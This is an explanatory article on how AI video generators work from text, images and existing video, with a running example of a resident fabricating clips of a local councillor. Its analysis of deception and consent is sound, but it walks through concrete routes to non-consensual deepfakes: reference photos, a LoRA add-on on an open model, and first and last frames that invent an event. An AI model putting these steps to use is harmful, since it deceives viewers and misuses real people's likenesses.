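# Video generation from text, images and existing video: how it is classified, and what realistic output means for deception, consent and misuse

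## How a video generator turns a text prompt into footage

An AI video generator is a program that produces footage, now often with sound, from material the user supplies. That material may be a written description, a photograph, an existing clip, a voice recording or several of these at once. Engineers call it the conditioning input, which the generator must follow, and classify generators by its type. Text-to-video generation starts from a written prompt alone. Image-to-video generation uses a supplied picture as a frame of the output, usually the first, while reference-to-video generation uses pictures only to show what a person, object or style looks like. Video-to-video generation edits or extends an existing clip, or borrows its motion.

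Much generated video now resembles camera footage, and the input may show a real person or event. This makes it easier to deceive viewers and to use people's faces without their agreement. A typed sentence and a photograph of a neighbour give a generator very different material, but it is less clear how much the danger depends on the kind of input, or which safeguards work for each kind. Text-to-video is the base case because the other modes mostly add inputs to the same machinery.

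Researchers had tried to generate video with neural networks for years before the results looked convincing. The survey *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the early work to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces clips while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Training was unstable and the clips lacked variety. Text prompts became common in 2022. CogVideo, from Tsinghua University, predicted a clip token by token, as a language model predicts words. Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video followed that autumn, and both used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. OpenAI's Sora, announced in February 2024, combined diffusion with the transformer, the type of network behind language models, and made clips up to a minute long. By the end of that year, Kuaishou's Kling, Runway's Gen-3 and Google's Veo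 2 were competing with it.

OpenAI has since closed Sora, and most of the leading systems of late 2026 are Chinese. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, released in July, is arguably the strongest. In *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, a market report from late September, Yang Chen described it as the first choice of many creators and said the Seedance line had set a new standard of realism. It generates thirty-second takes, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips in one request, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026). Kuaishou released Kling 4.0, which also generates thirty-second videos, on 15 October, as Yang Liang (2026) reported in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 matches that length, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second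 video model, days after raising $10bn*. gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026) rates Kling 4.0 roughly level with Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5. The main American system is Gemini Omni, which takes text, images, audio and video together, as Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* explains. It replaces Veo in the Gemini app, where Google offers ten-second clips.

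Most of these companies publish little about how their systems work. DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, for example, lists the architecture, size, training data and methods of the earlier Seedance 2.0 as undisclosed. Alibaba, however, released Wan 2.1 openly in early 2025, and its Wan Team (2025) described the model's design at length in *Wan*. Li and colleagues treat that design as the dominant one of 2024 and 2025. The closed systems therefore probably share its outline, though nobody outside the companies can check the details.

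### Drawing one video from many

The usual mathematical statement of the task is short:

v ~ p(v | c)

A video generator can be described by a probability distribution, p(v | c), where v is a whole video and c is the conditioning input. The distribution gives the likelihood of every possible video given that input, and the generator draws one video from it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets c stand for text, an image, the opening of a video, audio, a camera movement, a path of motion or a layout. The same formula therefore covers every kind of generator, and the kinds differ only in what the user supplies as c.

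A prompt makes some videos more likely than others, but it does not determine a single video. "A dog runs along a beach" makes an enormous number of clips likely, with different dogs and beaches, and makes a clip of a kitchen very unlikely. Random numbers determine which of the likely clips the generator produces. Submitting the prompt again with new random numbers produces a different dog, while reusing the same numbers and settings normally produces the same clip.

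A neural network learns to approximate p(v | c), which nobody can write down as a formula, by training on captioned images and videos. Wan was trained on billions of them.

### Compression

Raw video is too large for the network to process directly, so Wan works on a compressed version. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, does the compression. Its encoder turns a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns such a grid back into pixels. The autoencoder is trained to make the decoded video match the original pixel by pixel and also look right, according to measures that approximate human perception. The decoder therefore learns to add plausible fine detail that the latent is too small to store.

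In *Wan*, the encoder turns a video of 1 + T frames, each H pixels high and W wide, into a grid of 1 + T/4 by H/8 by W/8, with 16 numbers at each position. The formula counts the first frame separately because the encoder compresses it only in space. For a clip of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels, about five seconds at 16 frames a second, T is 80, so the grid has 21 steps in time, 60 rows and 104 columns.

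| Form of the clip | Dimensions | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, three colour values each | 81 × 480 × 832 × 3 | 97,044,480 numbers |
| Latent, 16 values per position | 21 × 60 × 104 × 16 | 2,096,640 numbers |
| Tokens that enter the transformer | 21 × 30 × 52 | 32,760 tokens |

The latent is about 46 times smaller than the pixels. A text-to-video system uses the encoder only during training, to compress real footage. At generation time there is no clip to compress, so the system fills an empty grid of the latent's shape, which the decoder turns into pixels.

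### From noise to a clip

Filling the grid is the job of the diffusion process, which Wan uses in a version known as flow matching. During training the computer takes the latent of a real clip, x₁, and a grid of the same shape full of random noise, x₀. It picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the clip. The straight route from one to the other has the direction x₁ − x₀, which engineers call the velocity. The network u receives the mixture, the time and the caption, and has to predict that velocity. Training adjusts it to make the average squared error as small as possible:

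loss = average of ‖u(xₜ, c, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Generation follows the same route with no clip at the end of it. The system fills the grid with noise, computes a velocity, moves the whole grid a small way in that direction and repeats. With N equal steps, each update is

x at time t + 1/N = xₜ + (1/N)·u(xₜ, c, t)

Wan typically takes around 50 steps.

A straight line needs 50 steps because the network minimises squared error, so it outputs the average of all the velocities compatible with its inputs. At the start those inputs are noise and a caption, so the average covers every clip that could fit the caption and points towards a blur. A small step in that direction makes some clips more compatible with the grid than others. The next average therefore covers fewer clips, and so on until one remains. Broad layout tends to settle in the early steps and texture in the later ones.

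A second family of generators, which includes CogVideo, predicts video tokens one after another. Li and colleagues note that recent open models mostly use diffusion instead.

### Attention across space and time

The network that predicts the velocity is a transformer. It divides the latent into patches of two by two positions and turns each patch into one token. In the example, this produces 32,760 tokens, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels for up to four frames.

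Inside the transformer, an operation called attention lets every token draw on every other. Each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Wan applies this across the whole clip at once. A patch of a jacket in the first second therefore exchanges information with patches of the same jacket in the fifth, which helps to keep its colour steady when the wearer turns round. Some earlier designs saved effort by comparing patches within a frame first, then comparing the same position across frames.

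Full attention takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. At 720 by 1,280 pixels, the same 81 frames make 75,600 tokens, 2.3 times as many, and need 5.3 times the comparisons. A thirty-second clip at the lower resolution would make 188,760 tokens and need 33 times the comparisons of the five-second one. The Wan Team found that at a million tokens, attention can account for 95 per cent of training time. Producing thirty-second takes was therefore a real engineering advance. ByteDance has said little about how it did this, except that the architecture of Seedance 2.0 is "sparse", which usually means that a network skips part of the computation.

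### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder, a type of language network, first turns each piece of the prompt into a list of numbers. Wan uses an encoder named umT5 and feeds the transformer 512 text tokens. The encoder processes text in both directions, so in "a red umbrella" the numbers for "red" also reflect the word "umbrella". When the Wan Team compared umT5 with two larger language models, umT5 gave the lowest training loss.

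The text then enters by cross-attention, which uses the formula above but takes the queries from the video tokens and the keys and values from the text tokens. This lets each patch draw more on some words than on others. For example, a patch where the umbrella is forming can put most of its weight on "red" and "umbrella" and little on "street". This happens in every transformer block at each of the 50 steps. HunyuanVideo, an open model from Tencent, instead puts text and video tokens into one sequence and runs attention over all of it.

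Cross-attention alone tends to give footage that follows the prompt loosely. Generators therefore add classifier-free guidance, a method that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022 and that Wan also uses. During training the engineers blank out the caption for a share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict velocities both with a caption and without. At each step of generation the system computes both and combines them:

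û = u(xₜ, ∅, t) + s·[u(xₜ, c, t) − u(xₜ, ∅, t)]

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. With s = 0 the system ignores the prompt, and with s = 1 it uses the ordinary prediction. With s above 1, it exaggerates the difference. Suppose the prediction for one number in the grid is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At s = 5, the system moves by 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7.

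Guidance approximately replaces the distribution p(v | c) with one proportional to p(v)·p(c | v)ˢ. The term p(c | v) measures how well caption c fits video v, so raising s favours videos that clearly match the caption. It also makes clips from the same prompt more alike, and very high values cause harsh colours and distorted shapes.

Guidance also requires running the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. The Wan Team noticed that the two predictions become similar late in the process, so they reuse one for the other at some steps. Together with a similar shortcut for attention, this made generation 1.62 times as fast. The similarity suggests that the prompt mainly affects the early steps, when subject and layout are still undecided, and that the later steps depend mostly on the partly formed picture.

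After the last step the decoder converts the grid of 21 by 60 by 104 into 81 frames.

### What words settle and what they leave open

The generator starts with a prompt of at most 512 tokens and a grid of more than two million random numbers. Words work well for specifying categories, such as a dog, a beach, dusk or a slow pan to the left, but they work poorly for specifying one instance of a category, and they cannot give the exact position of a hand in the fortieth frame.

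The video may not include even what the user asks for. On the Wan Team's own benchmark, the larger Wan 2.1 model scored 0.952 for showing a single requested object, 0.860 for showing several, 0.590 for putting objects in the requested positions and 0.527 for camera movement. Those scores date from early 2025, and later systems have improved. For example, Kuaishou announced better handling of camera directions in Kling 4.0.

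Some generators add detail to the prompt before the video network starts. Users write short prompts, whereas training captions are long, and this mismatch lowers quality. Wan therefore uses a language model to rewrite each prompt in the style of the captions. In one example from *Wan*, the original prompt is "The camera follows a motor-boat chasing dolphins in the sea." The rewritten version adds a driver in a helmet and life jacket and describes the driver's expression. Yang Liang reported that Kling 4.0 also expands prompts and accepts up to 8,000 tokens of text.

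The footage also depends on the model's training data. Pretrained models tend to reproduce what Li and colleagues call the "average" web video, and developers use further training to move them away from it. That average depends on which videos the developer kept. The Wan Team's first filters removed about half of the candidate material. The team threw out amateur footage with pronounced camera shake and reduced the share of interviews and people chatting, because little moves in such clips. These choices don't prevent a model from imitating a wobbly phone recording of somebody talking, but they leave it fewer examples to learn from.

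### People whom a prompt can reach

The limits of text matter most for faces. A text-to-video model can show a particular person only if training has linked some words to that person's face. The Wan Team built a model to caption their training videos and taught it to recognise celebrities, landmarks and film characters, using a set of images covering thousands of identities. Such a captioning model can put a famous person's name into the caption, and the video model then trains on the name and the face together. If someone appears in no captioned footage, the text encoder still processes their name, but the video model generates a stranger who looks the way people with such a name and job look on average in the data.

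A prompt that names nobody can still be harmful, because a model can generate a real person's likeness from a description, provided that person is in its training data. For example, most readers of the prompt "an elderly physicist with wild white hair sticks out his tongue, black-and-white photograph come to life" will picture Albert Einstein. A model trained on web images will very probably produce him, since the famous photograph has circulated for decades under many different captions. Job titles work the same way when one person has held the office in front of many cameras, and so do costumes and catchphrases. The prompt-rewriting step may add to the effect, because a language model can identify who fits a description and fill in that person's features. A service that only searches prompts for famous names would miss the Einstein prompt.

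A resident might use a phone to film ten seconds of a local councillor speaking at a public meeting, and later save one still from the clip. The councillor is not famous. She has appeared in the local paper a few times and perhaps in some council webcasts, but that is most likely far too little public exposure for a model to have learned to associate her name with her face.

The resident can describe her instead. Suppose the description lists ten features, such as short grey hair and red glasses, and each one rules out half the remaining population. About one person in 1,024 would fit, which is nearly a thousand people in a city of a million. Adding more adjectives gives limited help, because people recognise a face by proportions for which ordinary language has few words. A user could still get a likeness by chance, by generating many clips and keeping the closest. *ByteDance Bids for Video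 Leadership* puts the price of Seedance 2.0 at $0.30 per second through one provider, so a ten-second attempt costs $3. If one attempt in a thousand came close enough to fool her neighbours, which seems generous, the likeness would cost around $3,000.

Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a small set of examples, can get round this. Li and colleagues list personalisation among its common uses. With enough pictures of the councillor and an open model such as Wan 2.1, somebody could train the model to link a word to her face, after which a text prompt would be enough. But pictures of her would still have been used, during training, and anyone who inspects only the prompt will not see them.

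Text prompts can also be used to harm her without showing her. A prompt can produce a flooded high street or an angry crowd outside a town hall, and a false caption can attach her name to the scene. For footage of her face, the resident needs pictures and already has one in the still from the phone.

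## Generating video from images

A video generator can use the resident's still of the councillor in two ways. In image-to-video generation, the still is the clip's first frame, so her face, her jacket and the wall behind her start in the same positions as in the still. In reference-to-video generation, the generator keeps only her appearance and can place her anywhere.

People often confuse using a picture as the first frame with using it as a guide to appearance, partly because many researchers call the picture a "reference" in both cases. *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) explains in a footnote that its reference image is the opening frame and not just a guide to someone's appearance. In *Tuning-free Visual Effect Transfer across Videos*, Jones, Abdal and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly, for an image or video that is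 not spatially aligned with the output. Alignment is a good way to tell the two uses apart. If a lamp is in the top left corner of a first frame, the clip starts with the lamp there, whereas a lamp in a reference picture may appear anywhere in the clip or not at all.

### The picture as the first frame

Some early image-to-video systems, such as Stable Video Diffusion, took a picture and no prompt, as Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Image-to-Video Diffusion*, so users could not say what should happen next. Current systems usually take a picture I together with a prompt c. Li and colleagues write the task as

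v ~ p(v | c, I), with v₀ ≈ I

where v₀ is the first frame of the video. The match is approximate because the picture goes through compression and comes back slightly changed.

*Wan* describes the steps. Suppose the resident wants 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels.

1. The system places the still in front of 80 blank frames filled with zeros, which gives it a sequence as long as the finished clip.
2. The encoder compresses this sequence into a latent of 21 by 60 by 104 positions, with 16 numbers at each.
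3. The system makes a mask, a grid of ones and zeros, in which 1 means "keep this frame" and 0 means "generate it". The encoder merges frames in fours, so the system groups the mask values in fours too, which gives four mask numbers at each position of the latent. As 81 is not a multiple of four, the released code counts the first frame's value four times.
4. At each position the system stacks the 16 numbers of the noisy grid, the 16 of the compressed still and the four of the mask, making 36 in all.

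The transformer receives this stack at every step of generation. The noisy part changes each time, while the still and the mask stay the same. Attention spreads the colour of the jacket and the shape of the face to later frames. The stack is deeper than in text-to-video generation but covers the same positions, so the transformer still processes 32,760 tokens and the picture adds little computation.

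A text-to-video model accepts only 16 numbers per position, so the Wan Team added an input layer for the larger stack and set its weights to zero at the start of training. The picture had no effect at first, and the model learned to use it during training. The team also found that the frame alone gave too little context, so they added CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP summarises the whole picture and passes the summary to the transformer through cross-attention.

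Guidance, the method that exaggerates the effect of the prompt, needs a small change:

û = u(xₜ, ∅, I, t) + s·[u(xₜ, c, I, t) − u(xₜ, ∅, I, t)]

Both predictions use the picture I, so its effect largely cancels out of the bracket. Raising s therefore makes the clip follow the words more closely, but not the picture.

Training examples for this task are easy to make because any captioned clip can be used, with its first frame as the input and the rest as the target. The Wan Team found that the model had difficulty learning from clips that soon stopped resembling their first frame, so the team kept only clips whose later frames stayed similar to the first. The training data therefore included few clips in which the camera turned away or the scene changed completely.

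The councillor's clip uses the still as its first frame, so it starts with an accurate picture of the room, her jacket and the people sitting behind her. The generator invents everything that follows. If the resident's prompt has her tear up a petition and laugh, the generator makes up the petition, the laugh, her teeth, the side of her head when she turns and any part of the room that the still did not show. It also animates the people behind her, who may start laughing too, although the prompt never mentioned them.

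Videos generated from an image often show less motion than the prompt describes. *Identifying and Solving Conditional Image Leakage in Image-to-Video Diffusion Model* (2024) attributed this to "conditional image leakage", in which the model relies too heavily on the supplied image. *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* traced the problem to attention. The researchers made 50 clips with the text-to-video version of CogVideoX, then gave each clip's first frame to the image-to-video version with the same prompt and random seed. Both versions therefore had the same first frame, but in the image-to-video version the later frames put much more attention on it, especially in the early generation steps that determine the large movements.

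The researchers then subtracted a constant, γ, from the attention scores that linked later frames to the first. Because attention passes its scores through an exponential, this multiplies the first frame's weight by e^−γ (0.55 at γ = 0.6) before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Doing this during the first fifth of the steps raised the share of Wan 2.2's clips with substantial movement from 51.7 to 64.8 per cent, while a score for video quality barely changed, from 58.0 to 57.7. At γ = −2, which multiplies the weight by 7.4, a car and some galloping horses hardly moved. When γ was too high, objects began to change their appearance during the clip. This is good evidence that attention to the first frame causes the stillness, since the team could increase or reduce it without changing the input image or retraining the model.

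### Adding a last frame

A user can also supply the final frame. The system follows the same steps, but also puts this second picture in the last of the 81 places and sets the mask to 1 there. The generator must then produce a plausible transition between the two pictures. For this task, the Wan Team trained on more clips whose first and last frames differed a lot.

Adding a last frame to the first gives the generator a second fixed view of the person but less freedom in between. *Chronos* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on a set of 100 videos in which people and objects go through several actions. Switching from a model that takes only the first frame to one that takes both raised the score for matching the subjects from 0.534 to 0.591 and lowered the score for the amount of movement from 0.196 to 0.151.

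A video generated from two genuine photographs can show an event that never happened. Suppose the resident has one still of the councillor listening to a speaker and another of her walking to the door an hour later, when the meeting had ended. A generator given these as first and last frames will join them into a single continuous action, in which she gets up and leaves while somebody is talking, which she never did.

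### The picture as a reference

Jones and colleagues list three ways to get a reference into a generator: cross-attention, extra tokens, and training for each new reference.

For cross-attention, a separate network first summarises the picture as a list of numbers, which the video tokens draw on just as they draw on the words of the prompt. This network may be built for face recognition, or it may be a general one such as CLIP. The Wan Team decided against both. A face-recognition network can miss scars or stickers, and it works poorly on small, dimly lit or partly covered faces. CLIP mostly captures the general content of a picture, which is not enough to tell one woman with short grey hair from another.

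One system instead passes the face through the video encoder. It cuts the face out of the picture, places it on a black canvas the size of a video frame and adds this canvas before the clip as an extra frame. The mask marks the extra frame as given and all the real frames as missing. Self-attention then lets every part of the clip draw on the face directly. The method is almost the same as for a first frame, except that the canvas is not part of the finished clip. *Spatial-Temporal Decoupled Reference Conditioning for Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation* (2026), which describes a similar design, calls the stored face a "non-decoded identity memory".

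Each reference picture makes the sequence longer, which a first frame does not. At 480 by 832 pixels, one picture adds 1,560 tokens. Five add 7,800, lengthening the sequence by 24 per cent, so the transformer has to make 53 per cent more comparisons between tokens.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vera*, split what a video token receives from attention into two parts:

O = A₁·V₁ + A₂·V₂

V₁ holds the values of the video tokens and V₂ those of the reference tokens, while A₁ and A₂ are the attention weights on each. The term A₂·V₂ is therefore the information from the pictures of the person. Vera strengthens this term in the middle layers of the transformer, where the clip gains most of its facial detail. In the early layers, it stops the reference tokens from taking information from the clip, which is still mostly noise and would blur them.

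Strengthening the reference can cause pose locking, in which the person keeps the pose of the picture regardless of the prompt. Training is partly responsible. If the picture and the clip in a training example come from the same few seconds of footage, the model can do well by copying the whole picture, including its pose, lighting and background. Xu and colleagues therefore paired each clip with pictures of the same person from other parts of the source video and removed near-duplicates, which left about a million pairs. Other teams give the model more views of the person. *Slot-ID* (2026) takes the face from a video, and *ARGUS* (2026) accepts either several images or a video. For systems like these, the resident's original ten-second recording would be more useful than the still.

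With the still as a reference, the resident could ask for a clip of the councillor taking an envelope from a man in a car park at night. The car park, the man, the envelope and her coat would all be invented. Only her likeness would have any basis in fact, and the generator would still have to fill in her height, her walk and, if the still shows her from the front, her profile. A camera would have recorded none of the frames, and nothing of the council meeting would need to remain in the clip.

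### Training an add-on for one person

The older way to reproduce a particular person is to fine-tune a model on pictures of them. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field moved from training for each subject to methods that take a face as input, and then to systems that accept several subjects of any kind. Fine-tuning is still used because it works with open models and needs no special design.

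It usually leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is a large table of weights in the model, LoRA replaces it during generation with

W + B·A

where B and A are two narrow tables and only they change during training. For a W of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, which is the size of many of the tables in the larger Wan 2.1 model, an add-on of rank 16 has 163,840 numbers in place of 26.2 million, or 0.6 per cent as many. The result is a small file that holds one person's likeness and works for anyone who has the base model.

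| Method | Pictures of the person | Training for each new person | What the pictures fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | One | None | One whole frame |
| First and last frames | Two | None | Two whole frames |
| Reference-to-video | One or more | None | Appearance |
| LoRA add-on | Usually several to a few dozen | Yes, by the user | Appearance |

Reference-to-video moves the work from the user to the developer. The Wan Team searched roughly a hundred million videos to build a training set of about ten million, with an average of five cut-out faces per video. Once a company has done this, a user can use a new face by uploading it once.

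This matters most for people who are not famous. A film star has thousands of published photographs, taken in different light and from many angles, which are enough to train an add-on. The councillor has a few newspaper pictures. The resident's ten-second recording contains about 300 frames at 30 frames a second, but they show nearly the same view and would give an add-on little information about the rest of her head. When generators needed a varied set of pictures and a training run, the shortage of pictures gave most private people some protection. A single clear photograph is now enough for an attempt, though the likeness may still be poor.

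### Measuring whether it is the same face

Researchers usually judge the likeness with a face-recognition network such as ArcFace. The network turns a face into a list of numbers, and the researchers compare the list a from the supplied picture with the list b from a frame of the clip:

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and unrelated faces score near 0. Two ordinary photographs of the same person often score well below 1, because age, light and angle all affect the numbers. A clip's score is an average over many frames.

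On this measure, the 2025 version of Wan scored 0.553, while three commercial systems that the Wan Team did not name scored 0.566, 0.520 and 0.500. Xu and colleagues tested newer methods on 600 videos of 100 people. Vera scored 0.571, compared with 0.531 for VACE-14B, an open model built on Wan, and 0.495 for Phantom-14B, another open model. When Xu and colleagues trained a version of Vera without the extra weight normally put on faces during training, the score fell to 0.523.

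Scores from different tests are not comparable. With another recognition network, Phantom-14B scored 0.472 in *Vera* and 0.717 in *Chronos*, although both papers call the measure FaceSim-Cur. Scores depend on the people, the prompts and the size of the faces. Companies also use their own scales. In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance gave its model 3.35 for matching a person shown in a reference video and gave a rival, Vidu Q2 Pro, 2.00. ByteDance was testing its own product, and its scores cannot be converted into ArcFace scores.

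A person's face can change during a clip even when the first frame shows it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, tested Wan 2.2 on 600 scenes with small faces, and the model scored 0.578. The faces in their training data were at most 100 by 100 pixels, or about 40 tokens after Wan 2.1's compression. The researchers argue that small errors build up as the clip is generated and pull the face towards an average one. The model is trained on noised versions of real footage, so it gets little training in correcting its own errors.

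Reference tokens can help here, so the two uses of a picture can be combined. In tests for *EditYourself* (2026), a system for talking-head videos, one speaker grew a beard within 72 frames when the model edited existing footage without reference tokens. With tokens showing his face, he kept his original appearance. In clips generated from a first frame, the tokens preserved the lower part of the face, but the hair, eyebrows and curtains still changed slightly.

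A more serious weakness of similarity scores is that a generator can raise its score by copying the picture. Shen and colleagues showed this when they trained Wan 2.2 to earn a higher face score. Their full method, which compared each generated frame with many views of the person and penalised large departures from the original model, raised similarity from 0.578 to 0.694. Without the penalty, similarity reached 0.754, but a language model judged 58 per cent of the clips unnaturally rigid. The figure was 7 per cent for the original model and 10 per cent for the full method. Some of the highest-scoring clips were close to a photograph with a moving background. In one example, the person did not open their eyes when the prompt asked them to.

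*Beyond Copy-Paste* found that copying also distorts rankings. It compared seven models using the usual method, which scores similarity to the supplied pictures, and two tests based on views the models had not been given. One test asked for the subject from a new angle. The other added noise to a real video of the subject and had the model restore it using pictures taken elsewhere. VACE-14B came first by the usual method and Phantom-14B last, but Phantom-14B led in the new tests. Human judges' preferences in 2,000 comparisons correlated at 0.82 to 0.91 with the new scores and at 0.14 with the old ones. The subjects were products and scanned objects, so the exact rankings may not hold for faces, but the weakness probably does, since Shen and colleagues found the same thing with people.

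Some evaluations now measure copying separately from likeness. *Aura* (2026) has a vision-language model give two marks out of five, one for whether the subject is recognisable and one for whether it looks pasted in. Both matter for deception, because a clip that fools the councillor's neighbours has to show her face and have it move naturally. The usual similarity score only measures whether the face looks like hers.

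### A photograph edited before it is animated

The distinction between a first frame and a reference blurs when a user edits a photograph with an image model and then animates the result. Chronos, a system built by Huang and colleagues, for example, gives reference photographs and a prompt to an image model, which produces a new picture of the person in the requested scene. A video model, either Wan 2.2 or Seedance, then uses this picture as its first frame. The system won one track of a 2026 competition in identity-preserving video and tied for first place in the other.

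On 100 test cases, the team compared this procedure with giving the photographs to VACE directly as references. The direct method scored 0.756 for identity and 0.176 for movement. Making a first frame and animating it kept less of the likeness but produced much more movement, scoring 0.674 and 0.500 with Seedance and 0.682 and 0.365 with Wan. First frames tend to limit movement, but this comparison does not isolate their effect, because VACE is a different generator and may have been copying the poses in the photographs.

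If a resident uses an image model to move a councillor from a meeting to a car park and then animates the result, the video step is image-to-video, because the edited picture becomes the first frame of the clip. But the whole procedure is reference-to-video, because the original photographs supply only the councillor's appearance. The first frame is as false as the others, so the clip is no better as evidence of what happened than one made directly from a reference.

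Smaller edits fall in between. Brightening the still leaves a true record of the meeting, but adding a wine glass to her hand makes the first frame false in the one respect that matters, even though the room, the jacket and the people behind her are real. The name "image-to-video" only describes how the video model used the picture. A viewer would need to know the picture's history before it reached the model to judge whether the first frame is evidence of anything. A genuine first frame can also affect how well programs detect that the clip was generated.

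## Generating video from existing video

The councillor's still came from a ten-second recording, and a generator can also take the whole recording as input. Video-to-video generation includes tasks ranging from removing a coffee cup to transferring one dancer's steps to another person. These tasks differ mainly in what they have to preserve from the original video.

| Operation | What it must preserve | What changes |
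|---|---|---|
| Extension in time | Every supplied frame | New frames come before or after |
| Outpainting | Everything inside the original frame | The scene continues beyond its edges |
| Editing a region | Everything outside the region | The contents of the region |
| Restyling | Layout and movement | Colour, texture, light or artistic style |
| Motion transfer | Movement | The body, and usually the scene |
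| Replacing a person | The scene, the camera work and the performance | The person's face, body and clothes |
| Effect transfer | The effect in one clip; the content and movement of another | The second clip gains the effect |

One product often does several of these jobs. When the American company Runway introduced its editing model Aleph, PetaPixel's *Runway's New Model Can Transform Existing Video Footage Using Just a Prompt* (2025) reported that the model could make a sunny park rainy, add a crowd, produce the next shot in a sequence or show the scene from a new camera angle. The new angle is hard to place in the table because it should preserve the event but shows a view that no camera recorded.

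### Partial noise and masks

The simplest mechanism changes the point at which generation starts. Instead of pure noise, an editing system can start from a mixture of noise and the latent of the source clip:

start = s·x₁ + (1 − s)·x₀

Here x₁ is the source latent, x₀ is noise and s is a number between 0 and 1. At s = 0.4, a 50-step process skips its first 20 steps, when much of the layout normally forms. The new clip therefore keeps most of the old layout, while the prompt can still change colours and textures. A higher s keeps more of the source. One value of s applies to the whole clip, so the method is better suited to turning a street scene into a watercolour than to changing one person's jacket.

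A related method, inversion, runs the diffusion process backwards to find the noise that would lead to the source clip. Generating from that noise with a new prompt tends to repeat the clip's movement. Zhang, Duan and colleagues use this in *S2V2V* to turn footage of a person lifting weights into a clip of a panda doing the same. They also track a few points in the footage, measure how the model's features at those points correlate from frame to frame, and correct the new clip at each step of generation if its correlations differ. The video model needs no further training.

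A mask specifies which parts of a video to keep, within the frame and over time. The kind of mask that keeps the first frame in image-to-video generation can also keep the opening seconds of a clip to extend it, the middle of every frame for outpainting, or everything except a coffee cup to edit only the cup.

Extending a clip from its last frame alone is the same as image-to-video generation. Using several frames also gives the generator information about the speed and direction of motion. To make a long extension, a system generates one segment after another, starting each from the end of the previous one. Wu and colleagues note that this keeps short-term motion but gradually loses the original appearance and overall structure. As with face similarity, a nearly motionless continuation can still score well on consistency.

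Outpainting can require the generator to invent most of the frame. If somebody converts an upright phone video to widescreen without cropping it, the original fills only 32 per cent of the new frame. In a recording of a council meeting, the generator could fill the other 68 per cent with a packed room or empty chairs.

Compression may slightly change the parts of a video that a mask is meant to preserve, just as it may change a supplied first frame. According to Wu and colleagues, compression determines whether fine texture, fast motion and small objects survive. Editing software can avoid these changes by pasting the original pixels back over the preserved area.

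### Poses, depth maps and source tokens

Motion transfer copies the movement in a clip but not the appearance of the person moving, and it can do this by extracting the movement first. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Video Generation*, describe pose sequences, which reduce a body to the positions of its joints in each frame, and depth maps, which record the distance from the camera at each pixel. A pose sequence contains no information about hair or clothes, so a generator can fit a different person to it. A depth map also keeps the outlines of people and furniture, which makes it more useful for restyling a room. Errors in a depth map can distort the new clip's geometry, and a misplaced elbow in a pose sequence can bend an arm the wrong way.

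Many newer systems skip this extraction and put the source clip's tokens into the transformer beside those of the new clip. The model can then use attention to pick up details that a skeleton leaves out, such as a raised eyebrow. *Geometry-Instructed Video Editing* (2026) gives tokens from the same place and moment in the two clips the same base position code, and uses a constant offset to mark which clip each token belongs to.

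The disadvantage is the extra computation, since adding a source clip of the same size doubles the number of tokens and quadruples the comparisons between them. *TriDiT* (2026) shortens the source sequence, because many of its tokens repeat the same appearance and geometry. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each token of the new clip attend only to source tokens from the same moment. When each clip has 21 time steps, this cuts the comparisons between the two clips to one twenty-first.

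### How an editing system follows an instruction

*Kiwi-Edit* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open editing system built on Wan 2.2. The user supplies a clip and an instruction such as "turn the sky red", and can add a picture of the object or background they want.

1. A vision-language model receives frames from the clip together with the instruction. It condenses them into 512 tokens that represent the requested edit, and the video transformer draws on these through cross-attention.
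2. The video encoder compresses the source clip. The system turns the result into tokens and adds them to the tokens of the noisy latent:

   input = P(xₜ) + σ(t)·Pₛ(source latent)

P and Pₛ are the layers that turn patches into tokens, and σ(t) is a weight that changes during generation. The transformer then removes the noise in the usual way, and the decoder turns the result into the edited clip.

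The system adds the source video's numbers to those already in the sequence, so the sequence gains no tokens. The user doesn't draw a mask, so the model must infer from the instruction which parts to change, and it regenerates the whole clip.

When Lin and colleagues stacked the source and noisy latents as separate channels instead of using this design, the score for removing objects fell from 2.63 to 2.08 out of 5. Leaving out the changing weight σ(t), which they call critical, lowered the score only to 2.58. Their result does not rule out stacking in general, and *SemantiScene-Edit* (2026) presents a newer editor that uses it, trained on more than 1.2 million editing examples.

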